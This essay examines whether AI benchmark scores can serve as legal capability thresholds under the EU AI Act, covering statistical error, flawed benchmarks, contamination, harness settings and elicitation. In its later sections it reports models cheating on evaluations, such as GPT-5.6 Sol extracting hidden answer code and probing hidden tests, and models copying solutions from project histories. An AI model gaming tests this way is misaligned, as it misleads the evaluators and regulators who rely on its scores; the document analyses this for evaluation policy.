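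The cut-off is GPT-4o's score, so it has the same error. If the regulator published 0.99 as a fixed number, only the error in the new model's score would matter when applying the rule, although chance would already have affected where the cut-off was set. If the rule instead covered any model at least as capable as GPT-4o, the errors in both scores would matter. Wang found that the paired error of a difference between two scores is usually close to the error of a single score, here about 0.13. A model would then need to lead GPT-4o by roughly 0.25 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Qwen2.5-72B, which falls in the class when GPT-4o's score is the cut-off, leads by 0.115.

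### Ability in general or performance on one test

The error of 0.13 includes data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were on the test. Whether data noise should count depends on what the legal threshold is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Data noise affects only generalized accuracy, so the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes only from run-to-run variation and grading error.

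NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, one model could be clearly better than another at the GPQA-Diamond questions without good evidence that it is better at similar science questions.

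The two kinds of error cannot be separated with only one run per question, so the split for GPT-4o is unknown. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two-thirds of the variance in a single run comes from variation in the model's answers and one-third from the choice of questions. Applying those proportions to the index gives the following rough estimates, where "prescribed" means one run of MMLU-Pro and three of each other test.

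| What the rule measures | Runs | Standard error | 95% interval for GPT-4o | Other models inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on questions of this kind | One | 0.13 | 0.74 to 1.24 | 3 |
| Ability on questions of this kind | Prescribed | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.18 | 2 |
| Performance on these exact questions | One | 0.10 | 0.79 to 1.20 | 3 |
| Performance on these exact questions | Prescribed | 0.06 | 0.87 to 1.11 | 2 |

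The real proportions will differ between tests. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on both reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies, but answered individual table questions much more consistently than fallacy questions. But Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B remain within the interval in all four rows, so the legal reading changes the size of the problem but doesn't remove it.

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by what a model can do, not by how it performs on a named list of questions. This favours the general reading, which gives the larger error. Wang accepts the narrower reading when the particular questions themselves matter, as in a driving theory test that draws on a published list. A regulator could write its rule that way and gain certainty, but it would then have to explain why those 198 science questions should have legal significance of their own.

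A fair objection to the general reading is that the formula assumes the questions were drawn at random from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. In practice, question writers choose what to include, and GPQA-diamond is a deliberately hard selection. The interval of 0.74 to 1.24 therefore rests on an idealised assumption, and the true uncertainty about science ability could be larger.

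NIST also gets narrower intervals from the same data by replacing simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This method requires more assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check, and its results, like the Epoch index, would be harder for a provider to verify.

### Stable ranking and unstable classification

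Hobbhahn and colleagues call their method "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", partly because of a test in which they added random noise to every benchmark result. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they agree on none. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.966, so 9 of the 528 pairs swapped places. A standard deviation of 5 points gave 0.913, or 23 swapped pairs. For 10 points the study reports two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182, and only the second corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs (48).

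The paper describes these as big perturbations. The smallest, noise of 2.5 points, is big for MMLU-Pro, whose standard error is 0.4 points, but not for GPQA-diamond, whose standard error is 3.5 points. Adding this noise to all four benchmarks moves the index by about 0.13, the same as the chance error of a single run, so it is a fair simulation of repeating the evaluation with new questions.

The ranking changes little when the test is repeated, mainly because most of the 33 models' scores are far apart, but the classification of models near the cut-off is much less stable. If the printed scores are the true ones, the errors follow a normal distribution and the cut-off stays at 0.993, Mistral Large would land above the cut-off in about one retest in three, and there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the 32 other models would change class. With the prescribed runs on the same questions,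 Mistral Large would still cross the cut-off in about one retest in five.

### Measures built on a few long tasks

The intervals become much wider when a test consists of long tasks, because testers can run fewer of them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In January, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, or just under three hours to slightly over twelve.

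To get this figure, METR runs the model several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR accounts for this clustering by repeatedly resampling families, then tasks, then attempts to calculate the interval.

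The January figure came from an enlarged set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on the old set. From the old set to the new one, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. No rule uses a time horizon as a cut-off, but a 300-minute cut-off would have excluded Opus 4.5 on the old tasks and included it on the new ones.

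The statistical model also introduces error. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's software made the fitted curves too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches the 50% point at a longer task, so their horizons came out too high. METR (2026) reported in a note of 20 March that the correction cut recent models' values by up to 20%. A 7% cut would have been enough to take Opus 4.5 back below 300 minutes.

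In the same note, METR tried other defensible ways of analysing the data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon it had estimated at about 12 hours. Excluding the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model had done very well on a handful of optimisation tasks. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had improved, because the curve became steeper. A developer could therefore, in principle, bring a model below a legal cut-off by fixing its mistakes on easy tasks.

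The task lengths are uncertain too. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It reckons that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Allowing for errors in these estimates might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction as large as 60%, or none at all.

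The measurements still have value despite these findings. METR found that reasonable alternative analyses mostly gave results within the published intervals, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The intervals are wide enough to separate Opus 4.5 from GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, but not from GPT-5, whose interval was 117 to 480 minutes. One of the time-horizon research's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, thought that many people overstated its precision. The measurements are least precise for the most capable models, which a threshold is likely to target. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

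### Old models with new scores

A model's score can also change without a retest. Under the JRC formula, this happens whenever the regulator recalculates the averages, spreads and weights from a different group of models. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested this by removing models at random. The average tau was 0.978 after they removed 20 of the 33 models, and 0.813 when three were left. The ranking is again fairly stable, but the test does not show how far scores near the cut-off moved.

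The Epoch Capabilities Index is designed to re-estimate scores as results are added. A new result for one model can slightly change Epoch AI's estimate of a benchmark's difficulty, which changes the scores of other models tested on that benchmark. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revisit those reference points as it adds models and benchmarks.

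This is sensible for research because each update uses more evidence, but with a legal cut-off at, say, 145, a model could enter the class because of someone else's test results. Defining the cut-off as a reference model's current score would cancel any shift that affected the whole scale equally, but not changes in the gap between the reference model and the new one. A regulator could instead freeze the estimates for old models and benchmarks, and calculate only the new model's ability. Providers would then have stable official scores, but known mistakes, such as the one METR corrected in March, would remain in them until the next version.

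## Whether the score measures the capability the rule names

A score can stay the same on every retest and still be weak evidence of the capability the rule names. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational and professional exams, later proposed that testers set out their interpretation as an argument and give evidence for each inference in it.

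To apply a capability threshold, a regulator has to make four inferences: that the model's answers show the score is correct, that the score shows the model is good at tasks of this kind in general, that the model can do similar work outside the test, and that the legal category is about this work. A developer who thinks its score is too high can challenge any of these inferences, and so can a critic who thinks the score is too low. The evidence they need depends on which inference they challenge.

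### From answers to a score

In the invented case of the model that scored 61, the developer complained that 12 of the 100 tasks had faulty answer keys. This complaint could backfire, because a wrong key usually marks correct answers as wrong and so tends to lower a good model's score. If the model failed all 12 tasks, removing them raises its score to 61 out of 88, or 69%. If it passed all 12, its score falls to 49 out of 88, or 56%. The score would drop below the 60% cut-off only if the model had passed at least nine of them. The regulator would also have to reconsider the cut-off, because 60% on the faulty test may not represent the same ability as 60% on the corrected one.

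Even well-known benchmarks often have faults on this scale. SWE-Bench-verified, one of the two agent tests in the JRC basket, has 500 problems from public software projects. The model reads a problem description and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works and the rest of the program still runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

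Most of these faults lower scores. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't specify. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

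The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. The figure represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who solved every problem except these would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Because OpenAI sampled frequent failures, its audit was also unlikely to find the opposite fault, a test so lenient that it passes a bad fix. Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history, so outside confirmation of a rival's criticism is useful. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

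METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found less evidence of tests rejecting valid work. METR asked maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 31 fixes for 27 problems, all of which had failed the automatic tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. That is 3.7%, though with so few problems the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 18%. The two findings are compatible, since a model can write a bad fix for a problem that also has an unfair test. A developer contesting a score has to show that its own model's answers were right, so it needs evidence like METR's.

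OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass and raise scores. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the other review found it in 4.1%.

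The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. Lenient tests can account for about 4 of those points. The model therefore seems to have passed some tasks that OpenAI considered too strict or badly described, perhaps because it guessed well or had seen the solution.

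The audits are also open to dispute. An audit of the whole set, reported on the LessWrong forum in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two figures differ probably in part because they also count tasks with lenient tests, which are broken but easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to roughly 23% and 25%.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI had announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The update raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2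 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts by the aggregator Backlist. Such a correction could bring unchanged models into the regulated class, though a cut-off tied to a reference model would largely avoid this.

Independent experts could settle most disputes of this kind by marking the model's answers again. They should choose the answers at random from both the passes and the failures, because each side has a reason to submit only the errors that help its case.

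### From a score to ability on similar tasks

A correctly marked score can still be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem in SWE-Bench-verified for 15 turns, while another model rated how much they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. In one case, GPT-5 supplied only the problem's identifier, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix with its line numbers. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, OpenAI used a further judge to check the strongest cases.

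Recall of this kind proves that a model had seen some of the problems, but not how many points the model gained from them. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since a programmer who knew the software well might also guess what a later version contained. Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

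A developer facing a cut-off has a reason to allege contamination, because contamination would mean that its model is less capable than the score suggests. The argument is awkward because the developer would be admitting that it trained the model on the test, and the developer also holds most of the evidence. A regulator that accepted the argument too easily would reward careless handling of test questions. Testing the model on new, unpublished questions of the same type and difficulty would be a better check. If the model scores 61 on the old questions and 52 on the new ones, while models trained before the old questions were published score the same on both, memorization is the likely explanation for the gap.

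Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express the problem as a formula:

score = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the AI model's true quality, ξ is systematic error such as the gain from contamination, and ε is chance error. B is "benchmark validity", which in the paper's theoretical model depends on how well the questions distinguish the leading AI models. Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of ε but leaves ξ unchanged. B falls as AI models master the easier questions and as questions become known, so an old benchmark gives a less precise signal. The paper's model doesn't estimate how much information any real benchmark has lost.

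Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions and replacing them regularly, while publishing the procedures for writing and marking them. This would limit contamination, but a developer could not check its score on its own, as with the hidden test sets in the JRC proposal. For example, only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset, so it can check part of the test but its competitors cannot. An independent expert with access to the hidden questions could give all developers an equal chance to have their scores checked.

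Questions that no model has seen may still represent the ability poorly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% included any questions drawn at random from a defined set of tasks, although the usual standard errors assume random selection. The paper's example is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

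The review also found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) came with some evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate. A regulator could choose benchmarks that are much better than average, but it shouldn't assume that a widely used benchmark comes with evidence for the inference the regulator wants to make.

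A benchmark's name is also weak evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Capability benchmarks with different labels often ranked models as similarly as those with the same label. If the labels were accurate, two reasoning tests should agree more closely than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. BBQ-accuracy, which is meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

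This gives some support to a single index of general ability, but it is a problem for a rule that distinguishes between capabilities. A provider who argues that its model matches the leaders in knowledge but not in reasoning may be relying on a difference that the tests can't measure. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest, so tests might distinguish the skills better among frontier models alone. By contrast, Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so the outcome of a safety trigger like Vanschoren's could depend heavily on which test the regulator chose.

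### From test tasks to the real world

METR had maintainers review 265 AI-written fixes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that baseline. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score, and roughly half of the passing AI-written changes would not have been accepted.

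A developer could argue from this that SWE-Bench-verified overstates its model's usefulness. METR is cautious about that conclusion because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise the work. Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but others were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Poor style is a good reason to reject a change to a shared project, but it wouldn't make a model much less useful for cyberattacks, since an attacker's code only has to work.

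The best real-world evidence on a dangerous capability comes from biology, where frontier models had outperformed experts on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether such models help beginners in a laboratory. Of the 153 participants, all with minimal laboratory experience, 77 had access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. The researchers picked the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks and used them without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Both groups spent eight weeks on tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

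Four people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

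Other results suggest the models helped a little. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members got that far. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The interval for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

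This trial suggests that written tests exaggerated how much these models would help these beginners. A developer might cite it to argue that a high score on a biology test does not make a model dangerous. But the trial doesn't rule out that the models gave some help, and it didn't test people with laboratory training. Part of the gap between the test scores and the trial results may also come from how the participants used the models, as 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis.

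The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received in its last weeks, in August 2025. Neither a developer nor a critic can therefore use the trial to settle a dispute about what a later model can do. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

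A new trial would provide the most direct evidence, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. A regulator that waited for similar evidence on every model would often get it after the developer had released a successor. Smaller studies like METR's are quicker and could at least show whether models with higher scores also do better under more realistic conditions.

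### From real-world capability to the legal category

The regulator must also show that the test measures the ability the law is concerned with. The JRC index is at least about capabilities, which Article 3(64) uses to compare models. Recital 111 also calls for benchmarks to predict systemic risk, and it is much harder to show that questions about science and mathematics do this.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how far common benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's code of practice. The code lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, relevant to systemic risk. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had experts label a sample of 597 by the capabilities and propensities each question tests. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the whole set. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance,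 was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect.

None of the questions tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research. The researchers also grouped the labels under the code's four main systemic risks, using their own method because the code doesn't specify one.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most closely related capability |
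|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (manipulating, persuading or deceiving) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of these threats) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber capabilities) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 (evading oversight, self-replication, AI research) |

The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading, because the study counts ordinary factual questions as tests of a model's tendency to make things up, and it classes that tendency as manipulation. The percentages also depend heavily on one benchmark, MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The study lists 115,700 questions for MMLU, but the test itself has about 14,000, so the count seems to include practice material. Removing that material would not change the percentages that are zero.

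The zeros apply only to these six general benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests and did not examine the specialised, often confidential evaluations that organisations such as METR carry out for developers. Their study is good evidence that a regulator cannot assess loss of control with general knowledge tests, but it does not show that nobody tests for loss of control.

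A developer whose model has a high index score could argue that the model has no unusual ability in biology or cyberattacks, and a critic could argue that a model with a mediocre score is exceptionally good at one of them. Both would need results from specialised tests on enough models to show how well the general score predicts the specific ability. If it predicts well, the developer needs strong evidence that its model is an exception. An index that predicts poorly may still identify advanced models, but it will be a weak basis for claims about risk. Whether the Act lets a provider escape classification on this ground is also a legal question.

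### Why an imperfect proxy can still justify a trigger

A trigger only has to identify models that deserve closer attention, and an imperfect proxy can do that. If the regulator had to prove all four inferences beyond dispute, hardly any benchmark could support a rule. A minimum driving age is a poor measure of a person's judgement, but it is easy to check and works reasonably well across a large population. The AI Act already uses training compute as a proxy, and a benchmark score at least measures what the finished model does.

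The studies that criticise benchmarks mostly support this modest use. FrontierMath's rankings reportedly stayed similar after corrections to more than a third of its problems. METR says its findings are no reason to stop comparing models with benchmarks, and recommends treating benchmark results as one piece of evidence. Esposito and Zhang say old or contaminated benchmarks still have some use, although their scores become less informative.

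How good a proxy the score must be depends on the consequences of crossing the threshold. A rough proxy can justify requiring more thorough testing, because the extra tests may show that the first result was wrong, and a false trigger mainly wastes money and time. Taking a model off the market on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

Defending the score as a proxy works best against the complaint that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. If models with higher scores also tend to do better on real projects, the regulator can accept that the test overstates their performance and still use the score. The defence is weak when a developer shows that the grader rejected correct answers or accepted wrong ones, because the regulator can easily correct the score and get a better proxy. It also fails if scores stop predicting real ability among models near the cut-off, for example because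 the newest models have memorised the questions.

The AI Act names high-impact capabilities and treats benchmarks as one way of demonstrating them, so the Commission would have to defend the connection between benchmark scores and those capabilities. If a law made the score itself the trigger, as laws do with a person's age, a provider would gain nothing by showing that the score was a poor guide to its model's capability. When the Commission adopts a cut-off, it could publish results for a range of models on both the benchmark and more realistic tests, and update them as new models appear. A provider who believed its model was an exception could then run the same realistic tests and compare its results with the published ones.

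## How test conditions and strategic behaviour distort a score

Even a test with good questions and correct marking can give the same model different scores depending on how the testers run it. They write the prompt, choose the model's tools, set how much computing it can use on each task and decide whether to train it further beforehand. Evaluators call this elicitation because it aims to draw out the model's best performance. The testers also need a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory. When the regulator in the invented case gets 61 and the developer gets 58, they may simply have used different settings.

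### Why one model has many scores

The computing budget is probably the easiest setting to check, because testers can raise it until the score stops improving. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever allowed. The model's performance improved only slightly beyond 5 million tokens. With a much lower limit, the model might have run out of tokens on tasks it was able to complete.

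Safeguards distort scores most in tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers that block them, so a model may fail a biology test because it declines to answer. A refusal gives no information about what the model knows. Testers can avoid the problem if the developer switches off the classifiers and supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

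Fine-tuning, which is extra training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it as especially valuable for models that users can modify. If anyone can download and retrain a model, its score before retraining may be a poor guide to what it can do afterwards.

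### Two harnesses and two results on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple but unfamiliar computer games. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players. In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disputed the official score of 7.8% for its model GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, a technique called compaction. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced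 about a sixth as much output.

The benchmark's organisers had deliberately kept the harness plain to expose models' weaknesses and make comparisons fair. OpenAI's complaint was still reasonable, because customers get both settings in its own products. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

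| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost ($ thousands) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. With a cut-off of 50%, Astra would be in the regulated class on the Standard harness at high effort but not at medium effort. On the Provider Adapter, it would be in the class at every setting. A spending limit would not have settled whether Astra belonged in the class, because the runs that scored higher also cost less.

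ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its provider designed for it. People confused the two almost at once. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. A regulator could make the same mistake by applying a threshold based on old scores to a model tested with a better harness.

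Tools also make the scores harder to compare. In another set-up, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote small programs for individual games, such as maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

A provider's own harness does not always give the highest score. When METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, against 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness. The two runs did not use exactly the same tasks, but the gap is large. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a somewhat different kind of work.

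### Scoring a model that cheats

Testers must also decide what to do when a model gets the right result by forbidden means. METR (2026) faced this problem in June with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

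METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it above 270 hours. Sol would fall below a legal cut-off of 24 hours on the first estimate and above it on the other two.

Marking a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with programming work it did not do. Leaving the attempt out loses data, and in Sol's case this left METR with none on several of its most informative long tasks.

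METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also judged that Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that Sol did not reach the lower "High" threshold in that category either. These conclusions may well be right, but a rule based only on the time horizon could not have produced them.

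Cheating had much less effect on the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months earlier. METR found cheating in 14 of the 385 runs it reviewed. Counting those runs as failures lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. For Sol, the highest estimate was at least 24 times the lowest.

The wording of a test may also affect how much a model cheats. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measures cheating with its CheatBench benchmark. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. One of the researchers told IT Brew that an instruction like "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also thinks prompts and task instructions can influence the rate. An extra sentence in the instructions could therefore move a score across a cut-off.

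METR has since revised its tests. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should make it easier to distinguish strong models. But METR's staff had to judge some of the open-ended work themselves, so a developer could also dispute those judgments.

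### Which settings a rule should name

A regulator could require all providers to use one plain harness. Anyone with access to the model could then repeat the test, and the scores would be easy to compare. But a plain harness may leave out features that paying customers use every day, as it did with Sol. The score would then understate what the model can do in ordinary use.

If providers chose their own settings, those with models near the cut-off would have an incentive to choose settings that lower the score. A regulator could instead count the best score anyone has obtained within a stated budget, and use the plain harness as a check. This seems better suited to a law about what a model can do, but it would cost more. An unchanged model could also cross the cut-off a year after release because somebody built a better harness, so the regulator would have to specify whether that counts.

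If the cut-off is another model's score, as in the JRC proposal, the regulator should test both models under the same policy. It could run both in the plain harness or let each use its own provider's best features.

Classification under the AI Act depends on a model's capabilities, so the test should normally use a version without safeguards. Testing with safeguards on measures how much risk remains after release, which is a separate question. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, wants the Commission to have access to both versions (Uuk, 2026, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*).

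The rule for scoring cheating should also be set in advance, since otherwise each side will argue for the treatment that suits it. METR counts cheating as failure, which is a sensible default for tests of programming ability. It is less suitable for a cybersecurity test, where finding a hidden file may be the skill that worries the regulator. Publishing the score under all three treatments would at least show whether the choice affects the classification.

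### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that completes a task honestly can do that task at least some of the time, but a low score is poor evidence that a capability is absent. The testers may have lowered the score through weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt, a small budget or the wrong harness.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object that safety plans often take adequate elicitation for granted. They would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For misuse, they think a developer might justify its elicitation by giving testers better access than the public gets, including fine-tuning and models without safety training. For harm a model might cause on its own, testers need to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way at present to show that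 they have.

Publishing the assumptions would be useful and take little effort. But the proposal would also halt development if the developer could not justify them. Barnett and Thiergart themselves believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so the rule could stop a lot of work on models that are not dangerous.

High scores need checking too, since contamination or cheating can inflate them. METR treats its results as rough upper limits on real-world ability, because agents rarely do as well outside a benchmark. Even a model that could have scored higher with better elicitation may be less useful in practice than its score suggests.

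Developers have a commercial reason to get high public scores. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. If a high score brings legal duties, the same developer has a reason to prefer a low one. It can lower its score without falsifying anything by using a plain harness, setting a modest budget and stopping work on the prompt early.

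A regulator could compare the settings a developer used for its advertised scores with those it used for the official test, and ask about any differences. This would help with tests of general ability and perhaps cybersecurity, but less with tests of biological weapons capability, since companies have little reason to advertise those scores.

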